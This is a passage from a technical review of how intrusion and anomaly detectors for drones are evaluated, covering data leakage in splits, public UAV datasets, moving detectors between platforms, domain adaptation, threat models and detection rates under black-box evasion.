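Durán Paredes, León Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Machine Learning for Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, sorted the data by time and found only three separate episodes, each with a different mix of faults. Training, tuning and testing need one episode each, which leaves at least one of the three sets without some type of fault. They could not fairly test whether a model can tell the faults apart with that data, so they reduced the task to normal versus faulty. They then cut the timeline into ten blocks and randomly assigned whole blocks to the three sets ten times.

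They also checked how much each model relied on features that reveal the time or the stage of the mission. With all 72 features available, the five most informative were of this kind, including total energy used and the battery's estimated resistance. A strict version kept only 22 features, such as attitude, rotation rates and vibration.

Scores under this protocol were low. Logistic regression had the best average macro-F1 with all the features, at 0.65, and the best score with the strict set was 0.56. Every model had an average false alarm rate of at least 38% with either feature set. In a separate test for engine faults, removing the time-related features lowered a boosted-tree model's F1 from 0.93 to 0.43 and its balanced accuracy to 50%.

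The gap between these scores and 96.85% reflects other differences besides leakage. Durán Paredes and colleagues rebuilt the table from the raw sensor files after finding duplicated columns in the ready-made one, and their task had two classes where Gharami and Moni's had five. Their F1 scores also varied widely depending on how blocks were assigned, with standard deviations of about 0.15. Still, the 96.85% is no evidence that a detector would work on a new flight, because the dataset has hardly any separate flights to test on. Even the stricter test is less free of leakage than the paper's title claims. Its ten blocks come from three episodes, so parts of the same episode almost always end up in both the training and test sets, and the paper describes no gap between neighbouring blocks.

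With more flights, a team can compare several splits. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AeroTSBoost* with 1,389 real flight logs from UAV-SEAD. Their detector summarises windows of 96 samples, or 9.6 seconds, and a new window starts every eight samples. Consecutive windows therefore share 88 samples, so a random split would put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

Wei and colleagues instead trained on the early part of each flight and tested on the last part. They then repeated the test after discarding at least 10.8 seconds of data around each cut, and finally held out whole flights:

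| Test | AUC | AUPRC | Event F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last part of each flight | 0.952 | 0.752 | 0.534 |
| Last part, with gaps at the cuts | 0.944 | 0.607 | 0.477 |
| Whole flights held out | 0.933 | 0.639 | 0.411 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of samples that are anomalous, which was 10.6% in the first test. Event F1 counts each anomaly as a whole event and an alarm as correct if it overlaps one.

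Changing the split lowers AUC by at most two points but lowers AUPRC by 11 to 15. When anomalies are rare, a small rise in false alarms barely changes AUC but greatly lowers precision. Reporting only AUC could therefore hide most of the drop in performance on new flights. Not all of the fall in AUPRC is due to leakage, because the gaps also cut the number of anomalous test windows from 3,602 to 1,248, and AUPRC tends to be lower when anomalies are rarer.

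The event scores are upper limits because Wei and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 on the test labels, as they acknowledge. A team approving a detector should insist on a threshold fixed in advance. Results differ greatly between types of anomaly. For global position anomalies, the most similar to GPS spoofing, AUPRC on held-out flights was 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Each test had about ten such events.

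All of these anomalies are faults, and the same drone configurations can appear in training and test flights. Holding out whole flights is a good test of how the detector would perform on a new day's flying with a familiar fleet, but not of how it would perform on a new platform.

### What the public datasets contain

Testing a detector on a new drone under attack requires several real platforms, live intrusions and many independent flights. No dataset covered here has all three. The data in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) come from attacks on a custom-built drone, and those in *UAV-CAS* (Mishra, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) come from simulated attacks on drone swarms. An older dataset, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Intrusion Detection* (2020), is often called UAV_IDS.

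| Dataset | Real platforms | Intrusions | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV Attack Dataset, Whelan and colleagues | One (Holybro S500) | Live GPS spoofing and jamming; others simulated | A normal flight and an attacked one |
| Tello cyber-physical set, Hassler and colleagues | One (DJI Tello EDU) | Four, all live | 75: 35 normal, 10 for each intrusion |
| Custom drone, *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* | One | Live, including GPS spoofing, denial of service and replay | Five scenarios |
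| UAV_IDS | Three commercial drones | None | Lists traffic records, not flights |
| UAV-SEAD, Kabaoglu and Sariel | Six custom PX4 quadcopter configurations | None | 1,396 |
| UAV-CAS, Mishra and colleagues | None | Five types and nine combinations, simulated | 1,024 simulated one-minute runs |

UAV_IDS cannot test whether a detector notices an attack on a drone, although its range of drones makes it seem the best source for a cross-platform test. Gharami and Moni list them as the DJI Spark, the DBPower UDI and the Parrot Bebop. The dataset's label records only whether encrypted Wi-Fi traffic comes from a drone, and the "intrusion" in the title is a drone turning up where it should not be. Gharami and Moni treat the two classes as benign and anomalous, but the 99.99% accuracy they report is for telling drone traffic from other traffic.

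The UAV Attack Dataset contains real attacks, but its live spoofing is crude. In a facility shielded from outside radio signals, a signal generator provided the "true" position, in Shanghai, while a software-defined radio broadcast a false one near Hangzhou, more than 100 kilometres away. Even the autopilot's own check should catch a jump that large, so a detector that catches it may still miss spoofing that shifts the position gradually.

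The Tello flights are more numerous but very alike, since all of them followed the same line of four pads. For variety, the drone had a chance of performing a random action, such as a flip, above each pad. That chance was 10% in the first 20 normal flights, 20% in the next ten and 50% in the last five. *ISOT Drone Datasets* (2024), from the ISOT research lab, adds 23 gigabytes of captured traffic, also from the Tello EDU. Combining the two sources would usefully test a detector on another laboratory's recordings, but not on another model of drone.

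For the custom-built drone, the researchers discarded every window that spanned more than one label. This gives the model cleaner training examples, but it also removes the moments when an attack begins, which are when an operator most needs the alarm. It would be better to drop those windows from training but keep them in the test, and to score the detector on them by how many seconds it takes to raise an alarm.

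UAV-SEAD is the most useful of these sets for measuring false alarms. Its six configurations differ in weight, propeller size and sensors, but all are quadcopters on the same family of autopilot, and most of the flying was indoors. Only about four and a half of its more than 52 hours of data include a satellite position, so a detector for GPS spoofing would have little normal outdoor flight to learn from.

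A team could try to build a held-out platform test by combining datasets. Both the S500 and the custom-built drone underwent live GPS spoofing, so the team could train a detector on one drone's data and test it on the other's. The jamming and spoofing attacks on the S500 have no equivalent in the Tello data, and a Tello navigates with a camera and infrared sensors rather than satellites. For most intrusions, public data cannot separate the effect of a new drone from that of a new intrusion, a new laboratory or a new set of features. Researchers' scores from moving detectors between datasets may therefore reflect any of these changes.

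### UAV-CAS: many conditions, no real drones

Simulation is one way to fill the gaps, and UAV-CAS is the most systematic attempt among these datasets. It simulates the network of a drone swarm. Each drone is a software container that runs a real Linux network stack and sends images to two base stations. Every five seconds, the simulator moves the drones, calculates the signal strength on each link and sets the link's speed, delay and packet loss to match. The 1,024 runs cover every combination of 16 attack conditions (including no attack), four swarm sizes, four flight patterns, two radio propagation models and two transmitter powers. They produced 99,492 flows, each made up of all the packets between two endpoints.

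The five intrusion types are DoS, DDoS, blackhole, wormhole and replay. DoS and DDoS are floods of about 1,000 packets a second, DoS from one attacker and DDoS from several. In a blackhole attack, a network switch silently drops the victim's data, while a wormhole attack diverts it through the attacker.

Mishra and colleagues calibrated the simulator with measurements from AERPAW, an outdoor drone and radio testbed in North Carolina. The quality of the match depends on what they compared:

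- The model of how signals weaken with distance had a typical error of 4.4 decibels on held-out measurements from the campaign used to fit it, and 7.0 on an independent campaign. A standard industry model had errors of 7.3 and 13.6.
- Simulated speeds were fairly close to real ones for random flight and much less so for the grid pattern, with only one or two held-out flights for each pattern.
- When the simulator replayed 30 testbed flights, the median error in signal strength was 13.1 decibels, a factor of about 20 in power, even after correction for a constant offset. The correlation between simulated and measured signal quality over time was only about 0.09.
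- The overall spread of signal strengths was at a distance of 0.33 from one set of traces and 0.92 from another, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The 0.33 is the main evidence for realism, but its meaning is unclear because Mishra and colleagues describe the traces behind it as coming from a real measurement campaign in one section and as "digital-twin traces" in another. If they are digital-twin traces, the simulator's closest match is to another simulation. The calibration covers the radio links and the drones' movement, but not the attacks or the normal traffic, which uses ordinary web transfers in place of MAVLink. The dataset has no GPS spoofing, jamming or flight telemetry.

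The abstract reports that binary attack detection "saturates above 0.98" for all ten detectors tested. The table behind this claim compares normal traffic only with single-source floods. Normal flows average 0.63 packets a second and these floods average 176, so a simple limit on packet rate would separate most of them. The score is also a weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. The dataset has 58,589 normal flows and 1,223 from single-source floods. If the test kept that mix, a detector that labelled everything normal would score 0.97.

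The detectors did far worse when they had to sort flows into 15 classes, made up of normal traffic, five intrusion types and nine combinations. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, was the best overall. These are its F1 scores on some of the classes, beside those of a recurrent network (LSTM), the weakest overall:

| Class | LightGBM | LSTM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 56% | 13% |
| DDoS | 68% | 6% |
| Blackhole | 53% | 9% |
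| Wormhole | 56% | 0% |
| Replay | 14% | 1% |
| Blackhole with replay | 7% | 0.2% |
| DDoS with wormhole | 82% | 10% |

Naming the exact class is harder than raising an alarm, and a detector that confused two kinds of attack would still be useful. But LightGBM also often confused normal flows with attacks, scoring 56% on normal traffic. Blackhole, wormhole and replay flows have almost the same average packet rate and size as normal ones, and each detector examined one flow at a time. The labels may add to the difficulty. Mishra and colleagues label a flow as an attack if either endpoint is an attacker or a victim, so a victim's ordinary traffic can count as an attack even when the attack has not affected it.

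They also trained the detectors on single intrusions and tested them on the nine combinations. LightGBM's AUC was above 98% for all six combinations that included a flood. The ten detectors' AUCs ranged from 51% to 86% for a blackhole with a wormhole, and from 53% to 84% for a blackhole with a replay attack. This is a proper test of unseen combinations, though the detectors had trained on each attack separately. The high scores probably come from detecting the flood alone, which is just as conspicuous when another attack accompanies it.

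The ordinary scores come from a random 70/10/20 split of flows, so traffic from one simulated run can be in both the training and test sets. Mishra and colleagues recommend stricter splits for testing new conditions, such as holding out every run with random flight paths, or training on swarms of five drones and testing on swarms of 20. They do not report results for such a split, but the experiment would be informative and take little effort for anyone with the dataset. The dataset's 1,024 runs are variations on one simulated drone, so they should count as a single platform.

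### How many platforms are enough

Suppose a team tests its detector on several new platforms and it passes on all of them. The team has to define a pass beforehand, for example a detection rate of at least 90% with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. If a share p of all platforms would fail, and the team draws n at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

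p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Platforms tested, no failures | Share of platforms that could still fail |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A detector that succeeds on all three drones tested could thus still fail on most drones. One failure in ten platforms, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26% to 39%. With one failure, a team must test 93 platforms instead of 59 to bring the bound down to 5%.

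More flights on the same drones do not show how the detector performs on other drones, but they do give a more precise result for each platform, which the team also needs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 10% of attacked flights on one platform, the team needs 29 attacked flights on that platform without a miss. Repeating this on 59 platforms would take 1,711 attacked flights for each intrusion, more than the total number of flights in UAV-SEAD.

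The formula also assumes that test platforms are drawn at random, but researchers choose drones that are cheap, programmable and easy to get logs from, which is why the Tello and PX4 appear so often. Drones that share an autopilot are likely to share its failures, so testing ten PX4 quadcopters may reveal little more than testing two or three. Developers may also drop a platform because its data looks odd, and the detector might have failed on that platform. In all these cases, the true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests.

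The right population to sample test drones from is not obvious. A drone picked at random from all those in use would often be a popular consumer model, while a model picked at random from a list of manufacturers' products would often be a rare one. A detector could work on nearly every drone in the air and still fail on half of the models on sale.

An operator has an easier problem than a researcher, because the relevant population is its own fleet. If the fleet has 12 platforms, the operator can test all 12 and needs no statistical estimate. If it can test only six, it should pick them at random. If all six pass, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most three of the 12 (25%) would fail. For six drawn from an unlimited population, the upper bound would be 39%. The result holds only until the fleet changes, including through a firmware update.

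No similar calculation works for intrusions. A detector that recognises ten out of ten held-out types has passed a useful test, but the attacker will choose the next type rather than draw it at random, quite possibly because the detector is bad at recognising it.

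## Moving a detector to a new drone

When a detector does badly on a held-out drone, the cause can be anything from the drone's weight to the units in its log. Each difference between platforms changes the numbers that reach the model, even when nobody is attacking:

| What differs | What reaches the detector |
|---|---|
| Airframe dynamics | A light drone has to tilt further than a heavy one to hold the same speed against air resistance |
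| Controller tuning | With one tuning, a velocity error of 1 metre a second produces a tilt of 11.5 degrees. Doubling the gain makes it 22 degrees |
| Sensor noise | Normal readings scatter more widely around the values that the model expects |
| Sampling rate | A window of 20 samples covers ten seconds at two samples a second, but only two seconds at ten |
| Message formats | MAVLink gives attitude in radians and the Tello gives it in degrees, so a 10-degree tilt can arrive as 0.17 |
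| Missing features | A drone without a satellite receiver has no satellite count to report |
| Radio protocol | Frame lengths, address fields and packet timing change, or disappear |

Format differences are simple to fix but easy to miss, because the software usually keeps running. If a model trained on degrees receives radians, every tilt looks almost level, and the detector may never raise an alarm. A missing feature is harder to handle. Many developers fill the gap with zeros, as Islam and colleagues did in their experiments, but a satellite count of zero can also mean jamming. Adding an input that records whether the sensor exists avoids that confusion, although the model can then use that input to recognise the drone.

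Sensor noise matters most when the alarm threshold is fixed. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and a detector flags any reading more than three standard deviations from its expected value. The detector will flag 0.27% of normal readings, or about one every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. If the new drone's sensor is 1.5 times as noisy, the same threshold is two standard deviations away, so the detector will flag 4.6% of normal readings, or about one every two seconds.

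Normal behaviour also depends on the mission. Khanfor and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds for patrol flights, because movement alone can cause false alarms that a hovering drone would not. For network traffic, Mishra and colleagues measured how far packet timing shifted in their simulated swarms when one setting changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is larger the more two distributions differ:

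| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---:|
| Normal traffic, 5 drones and 20 drones | 13.2 |
| Normal traffic, low and high transmitter power | 8.7 |
| Normal traffic, spiral and random flight | 8.6 |
| Normal traffic and a flood from one attacker | 13.5 |
| Normal traffic and a wormhole attack | 8.4 |
| Normal traffic and a blackhole attack | 8.0 |

By this measure, enlarging the swarm changed normal traffic about as much as a flood did. The standard form of the measure cannot exceed 1, so these values are on some other scale and can only be compared with each other. Mishra and colleagues give no baseline, such as the divergence between two random halves of the same normal traffic. If that divergence were also about 8, swarm size would be the only one of these settings with a clear effect.

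### A normal flight that raises an alarm

A drone flying level at a constant speed tilts so that part of its thrust balances air resistance. The tilt follows from

tan(tilt) = ρ × A × v² / (2 × m × g),

where ρ is the density of air (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre), A the drag area (the frontal area multiplied by a drag coefficient), v the airspeed, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Here are two invented drones flying at 12 metres a second in still air:

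| | Old drone | New drone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mass | 2.0 kg | 0.6 kg |
| Drag area | 0.03 m² | 0.02 m² |
| Air resistance | 2.6 N | 1.8 N |
| Tilt | 7.7° | 16.7° |

GPS spoofing can make a drone tilt unexpectedly, so a detector might learn how much the old drone tilts at each speed and raise an alarm if the tilt is off by more than 4 degrees. The new drone's tilt differs from the old drone's by 9 degrees at 12 metres a second. The difference passes 4 degrees at just under 8 metres a second, so flying any faster sets off an alarm that lasts until the drone slows down.

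Raising the threshold to 10 degrees would stop these alarms. But the two drones behave alike when hovering, so the higher threshold isn't needed there, and it would miss an attack that tilted the hovering drone by 8 degrees.

A cruder detector, with a fixed tilt limit of 20 degrees, has the opposite problem: it becomes less sensitive when it is moved from the light drone to the heavy one. At 12 metres a second, an attack raises an alarm if it adds about 3 degrees to the light drone's tilt, but it has to add about 12 degrees to the heavy drone's.

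### The replication study

Islam and colleagues rebuilt published detectors and tested them on their original datasets, then on another one. The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets. LSTM is a recurrent network, 1D-CNN is a convolutional one, and ConvLSTM combines the two. DCA and CLCAN are convolutional networks with attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the most relevant inputs.

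| Model | Reported | Replicated | Other dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 96% (96%) | 85% (85%) | 70% (58%) |
| 1D-CNN | 96% (96%) | 92% (92%) | 70% (58%) |
| ConvLSTM | 99.99% (99.99%) | 99% (92%) | 70% (58%) |
| DCA | 99.7% (99.8%) | 92% (91%) | 70% (21%) |
| Autoencoder + decision tree | 95% (94%) | 93% (91%) | 90% (50%) |
| Autoencoder + random forest | 91% (91%) | 95% (92%) | 95% (93%) |
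| Autoencoder + nearest neighbours | 89% (89%) | 94% (91%) | 95% (93%) |
| Autoencoder + small neural network | 91% (93%) | 92% (88%) | 95% (93%) |
| Autoencoder + support vector machine | 84% (84%) | 90% (87%) | 95% (93%) |
| Stacked autoencoder | 99% (98%) | 99.6% (73%) | 74% (80%) |
| CLCAN | 99% (98%) | 66% (59%) | 99% (99%) |

Hassler and colleagues built the LSTM and 1D-CNN for the Tello. Most models were moved to Tokyo Drone Communication, a dataset of traffic records. CLCAN was developed on that dataset, so it was moved to a different set of drone attacks, as was the stacked autoencoder.

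The deep networks' scores seem to have dropped sharply on the Tokyo data, while most of the autoencoder combinations still scored well. Islam and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder with nearest neighbours or a support vector machine may generalise better than a deeper network. However, four classifiers have identical scores, and so do three networks. This is a reason to check what a program would score if it ignored its input.

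If a program gives every test sample the label of the largest class, its accuracy equals that class's share of the samples, q. If the averages weight each class by its size, its precision is q² and its F1 is 2q² / (1 + q). The Tokyo data has 52,586 records, and a version with artificial records added to the smaller classes has 37,039 in each of its four classes. The largest class therefore probably had 37,039 records originally, or 70.4% of the data. At that share, the program would have an accuracy of 70%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 58%, which are the scores of the LSTM, 1D-CNN and ConvLSTM. If the averages instead weight the four classes equally, its precision is 18%, its recall 25% and its F1 21%, which are DCA's scores.

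So these four networks probably labelled almost everything as the largest class. This may be because many values in the data look randomly generated. For example, CPU use runs from 0 to 100% with a mean of 49.9 and a standard deviation of 28.9. Random numbers spread evenly over that range would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 28.9. If the labels do not depend on the readings, no model can do better than always choosing the largest class.

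The models that held up may also have chosen the same class every time. Their identical scores (95% accuracy, 91% precision, 93% F1) match those of a program that always chooses a class with about 95% of the samples. The decision tree's 90% accuracy and 50% F1 are close to the result of random guessing in those proportions. Islam and colleagues do not give the class shares for this test, and 95% does not match the 70% in the Tokyo data. They also list dropping a Wi-Fi frame number as a preprocessing step for these models, but the Tokyo data does not contain one. The five results may therefore come from another dataset, and they are weak evidence that autoencoders help a detector generalise.

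### Retrained or moved unchanged?

An operator who installs an existing detector on a new drone needs to know how the trained model performs there. Retraining the same design on the new drone's data instead tests whether the design can learn a second dataset. Islam and colleagues describe models as "transferred", which suggests they moved the models unchanged, but they never say so directly.

The details suggest that the models were retrained for each dataset, since each has its own training split, scaling and labels. The Tello and Tokyo data also have different columns and classes, so a network trained on one could not process the other without new input and output layers. CLCAN's scores also suggest retraining, because a model that scored 66% on its own dataset would be very unlikely to reach 99% on an unfamiliar one without it.

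If so, the results do not measure how far a trained detector's performance falls on a new drone. Islam and colleagues cite a clearer example from ordinary computer networks, in which the accuracy of models trained on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset fell from 98% to 61% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset from a related project.

Attaullah et al. (2026) describe *RoboLSTM-IDS*, a recurrent network that uses a small set of automatically selected features. For each of five datasets, they chose new settings, retrained the model on that dataset's training data and tested it on the rest. They report accuracies between 98.85% and 99.62% and call this cross-dataset generalisation, but they never took a model trained on one dataset and tested it on another.

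Only one of the study's five datasets, the Tello data, comes from a drone, so the study tested only one drone platform. Two of the others contain ordinary network traffic, and the remaining two are versions of those with artificial samples added.

The detection rates are also unclear. For the Tello data, Attaullah et al. give a recall of 99.4% in one table and a true positive rate of 96.4% in another, although these are the same quantity. The true positive and false negative rates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 97.5%. Adding the false positive rate brings the total to exactly 100%, as it does for all five datasets, so the three figures are probably not rates in the usual sense.

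### What theory promises

The standard theoretical result on moving a model comes from Ben-David and colleagues, who published *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* in 2010. It limits the error of a detector trained on a source (here the old drone) and used on a target (the new one):

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

The source and target errors are the shares of samples that the detector labels wrongly on each drone. The other two terms depend on the family of models that the developer is choosing from, such as all networks of a certain design:

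- d is the divergence between the drones. Any two models in the family disagree on some share of the old drone's samples and some share of the new drone's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- λ is the best joint error, meaning the lowest total of source and target error that any single model in the family could achieve. It is large if the same readings are normal on one drone and a sign of attack on the other.

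A developer can estimate the divergence without attack labels by training a classifier to tell the two drones apart. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of new samples, a common approximation is d = 2 × (1 − 2e). Suppose the source error is 1% and λ is 2%. If the classifier can barely tell the drones apart and is wrong 45% of the time, d is 0.2 and the target error is at most 13%. If it is wrong 5% of the time, d is 1.8 and the target error is at most 93%.

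Two drones with different weights and sampling rates are easy to tell apart, so the second case is more likely. With a limit of 93%, the theory cannot rule out that the detector will fail, but it does not predict failure either. Even the 13% figure does not show that the detector catches attacks, because if attacks are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still have a low error.

The divergence and the joint error λ are both hard to estimate in practice. The target distribution includes attacked flights, but a team with a new drone usually has data only from normal ones, and it cannot estimate λ without labelled attacks. The result also applies only to that drone. A third drone would have its own divergence and joint error, as would the same drone if an attacker altered its inputs.

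The bound is more useful as a guide to what an adaptation method should change. Making the drones' data more similar lowers d, but it can raise λ if it removes information the detector needs to recognise an attack.

### Remedies and the data they need

| Remedy | Data needed from the new drone |
|---|---|
| Per-platform normalisation | Normal flights that cover its usual range of speeds, loads and weather |
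| Threshold recalibration | Further normal flights, separate from those used for normalisation |
| Physics-based residuals | Its mass and drag area, or a few calibration flights |
| Domain-adversarial training | Unlabelled flights with about the same share of attacks as the old data |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled flights, including attacked ones if the detector is a classifier |

**Normalisation** subtracts the new drone's average from each reading and divides the result by its standard deviation. If normal tilt averages 4 degrees on the old drone and 8 on the new one, with standard deviations of 2 and 4, then 8 degrees on the old drone and 16 on the new one both become 2. The method corrects differences of scale, but not differences in how quickly the drones respond. It also needs data from representative flights. If the team collects data only on a calm day and gets a standard deviation of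 2 for the new drone, with the average still 8, a 16-degree tilt becomes 4 and may raise a false alarm in the first strong wind.

**Recalibration** keeps the model and changes only the threshold, for example to the value that 1% of the new drone's normal samples exceed. This restores the false alarm rate but may sacrifice detection. Suppose that the detector's scores follow bell curves. On the old drone, normal samples average 0 and attacked ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. On the new drone, normal samples average 1 and attacked ones still average 4, but the standard deviation is 1.5:

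| | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old drone | 1% | 95% |
| New drone, old threshold | 19% | 87% |
| New drone, recalibrated threshold | 1% | 37% |

The team could set the new threshold from normal flights alone and see that the false alarm rate was back to 1%, but it would need attacked flights to discover that the detector now missed nearly two-thirds of attacked samples.

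**Physics-based residuals** replace a raw reading with the difference between that reading and the value a physical model predicts. In the tilt example, one steady flight in still air is enough to fit the formula to the new drone. The expected tilt at 12 metres a second is then 16.7 degrees, and the old 4-degree threshold works again. However, any error in the physical model carries over into the residual. A drone flying at 12 metres a second over the ground into a 5-metre-a-second headwind has an airspeed of 17 metres a second and tilts by 31 degrees. A formula that uses ground speed would be off by 14 degrees, so the detector needs an estimate of the wind. A residual like this also cannot reveal an intrusion that leaves the drone flying normally, such as a replayed command to return home.

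**Domain-adversarial training** aims to make different drones indistinguishable to the detector. One part of the network turns readings into features, a second uses the features to detect attacks, and a third uses them to predict which drone the readings came from. The first part is trained to make the attack detection more accurate and the drone prediction less accurate. Despite the name, the method does not involve evasion.

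Islam and colleagues recommend it for drones and write that such methods significantly improve performance on unseen datasets, but they give no results for drones. It can also fail badly if the two drones' data contain different shares of attacks. Suppose half of the old drone's samples are attacked and all of the new drone's are normal. If training succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution on both drones, so the detector raises alarms at the same rate on both. A detector that is perfect on the old drone would then raise a false alarm on half of the new drone's samples. If the team has only normal flights from the new drone, it should match them only to the old drone's normal flights.

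Results from image recognition suggest that methods of this general kind may bring only modest gains. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares a standard network with two versions of CausIRL, a method for learning features that stay the same across domains. CausIRL changed the average score by between −5 and +6 percentage points, depending on the version and the data, while pre-training the standard network on other images added 8 to 19 points. For drones, the 52 hours of flight data in UAV-SEAD would be an obvious choice for pre-training.

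**Fine-tuning** continues training on flights from the new drone, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it has learned. An autoencoder needs only normal flights. Fine-tuning a classifier is riskier. If every flight from the new drone is normal and every attack in the training data comes from older drones, the classifier can learn to recognise the new drone and label all its flights normal. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but not in use. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* reports that image models handled spurious correlations much worse than other kinds of shift, even when several of those were combined. This was with 1% counterexamples in the training data, so one or two attacked flights from the new drone may not be enough.

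Once a team uses a drone's flights for any of these remedies, that drone is no longer held out. A good score on its other flights shows that the detector works after being adapted with a certain amount of data, and the team should report that amount. To support a claim about the next drone, the team would have to repeat the whole procedure on a drone it had not used to develop the procedure.

### Does robustness to evasion survive the move?

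A detector can keep its ordinary detection rate on a new drone and still become easier to fool, because robustness depends on how far above the alarm threshold attacked samples score. If a typical attacked sample scores 0.5 above the threshold on the old drone and 0.2 above it on the new one, the detector catches both, but an attacker who can lower the score by 0.3 would escape detection only on the new drone.

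Recalibration can make this worse. In the bell-curve example, suppose evasion lowers every attacked sample's score by 1. The detection rate falls from 95% to 75% on the old drone, and from 37% to 16% on the new drone with the recalibrated threshold.

Researchers usually set the perturbation budget on normalised values, so tests with the same budget can allow the attacker different physical changes on different drones. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of 1 metre a second on a drone whose speed range is 20 metres a second, and 2 metres a second on one whose range is 40.

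Image researchers have begun to measure robustness to evasion and to distribution shift together. In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced the OODRobustBench benchmark for this purpose and used it to test 706 models. They found that robustness to evasion fell severely on shifted images, although the models most robust on familiar images also tended to be the most robust on shifted ones. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) applies the benchmark to models trained on small photographs. It reports separate scores for shifted images, shifted images under attack, and six types of attack not used in training. The equivalents for a drone detector would be a new drone without evasion, a new drone with familiar evasion, and evasion by a method not used in training.

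Hardening a detector may even make it work less well on a new drone. In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. Battery level could be such a feature if attacks in the training flights always begin late. An attacker who can change the inputs only slightly cannot hide a large difference in battery level. Disagreement between the satellite receiver and the IMU is a better sign of spoofing, but it is small and easier to hide. Adversarial training would therefore make the detector rely more on battery level, which would mislead it on a drone with a larger battery. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines how robustness to attacks and robustness to changes in the data distribution interact.

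Fine-tuning raises a similar concern, because it changes a hardened model using data that may contain no evasive samples. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) examines both kinds of robustness in fine-tuned image models. The shifts it tests keep the object but change the setting or style, for example from a photograph to a sketch. That is more like the same spoofing attack on a different airframe than a new type of intrusion.

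None of these studies tests drones. No drone detector discussed so far has a published detection rate under evasion on a platform that its developers clearly held out. Attaullah et al. state that robustness to adversarial threats "remains unexplored" in their work.

A team can fill this gap for its own detector if it has data from flights in which the new drone was attacked. It should finish adapting the detector, fix the threshold and then prepare new evasive samples against that final version. It should also set the limit on the attacker's changes in physical units, such as metres a second, so that the attacker has the same freedom on both drones.

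## Defining the attacker and measuring evasion

A detection rate under evasion means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do. A threat model sets this out: what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The evaluator should write it before testing, because it is easy to pick limits afterwards that flatter the detector. In this invented example, an attacker uses GPS spoofing to lead a delivery drone off its route:

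| Item | What the evaluator specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the flight | The smallest effect that counts as success, and how long it must go unnoticed | The drone is 20 metres off its route for 30 seconds without an alarm |
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker has the trained model, its data, its list of features or only a similar drone | The same model of drone and the published paper |
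| Channels | The signals or messages that the attacker can alter | Satellite signals only |
| Queries | How many trial inputs the attacker can send, and what response comes back | None during the flight |
| Perturbation budget | The largest change, in physical units and over time | A position error that grows by at most 1 metre a second |

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a threat model should describe the whole system, not just the machine-learning model. For a drone, that includes where the detector runs. When Richeson and colleagues attacked a Tello, a second computer on the Wi-Fi link altered the coordinates going to the drone and replaced the status messages coming back. Such an attacker can rewrite any reported value before it reaches a detector on the ground, but not the readings an onboard detector takes directly from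 the sensors. A GPS spoofer can change the drone's calculated position and, through the controller's corrections, its tilt, but cannot directly control its motor temperature.

The evaluator should also limit the attacker's queries. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises the common assumption that an attacker can query a network detector without restriction. One standard method tries two inputs per feature to work out a single small step, so 65 features require 130 queries. These would take 65 seconds on a detector that labels two samples a second, and any alarm during that time should count as a detection. But an attacker who buys a copy of the detector can run the trials in private, so the evaluator should set separate query limits for before and during the flight.

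### Five detectors under black-box evasion

Aboelmagd and colleagues tested how well an attacker without access to a detector's internals could evade it. They trained five detectors on Richeson and colleagues' Tello data, with false data injection as the only intrusion. For transfer attacks, they trained substitute models on the false data injection flights recorded by Hassler and colleagues. For query attacks, they sent trial inputs to the real detectors and adjusted those inputs based on the detectors' output.

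They used several methods of each kind. The fast gradient methods follow the gradient of the substitute model, and C&W (the Carlini and Wagner method) looks for the smallest change that works. The boundary attack needs only the detector's labels, and ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) uses its scores. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, the detection rates were:

| Detector | No evasion | Transfer: fast gradient | Transfer: C&W | Query: boundary | Query: ZOO |
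|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Support vector machine | 95.9% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Feedforward network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 99.6% | 68.6% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 32.0% |

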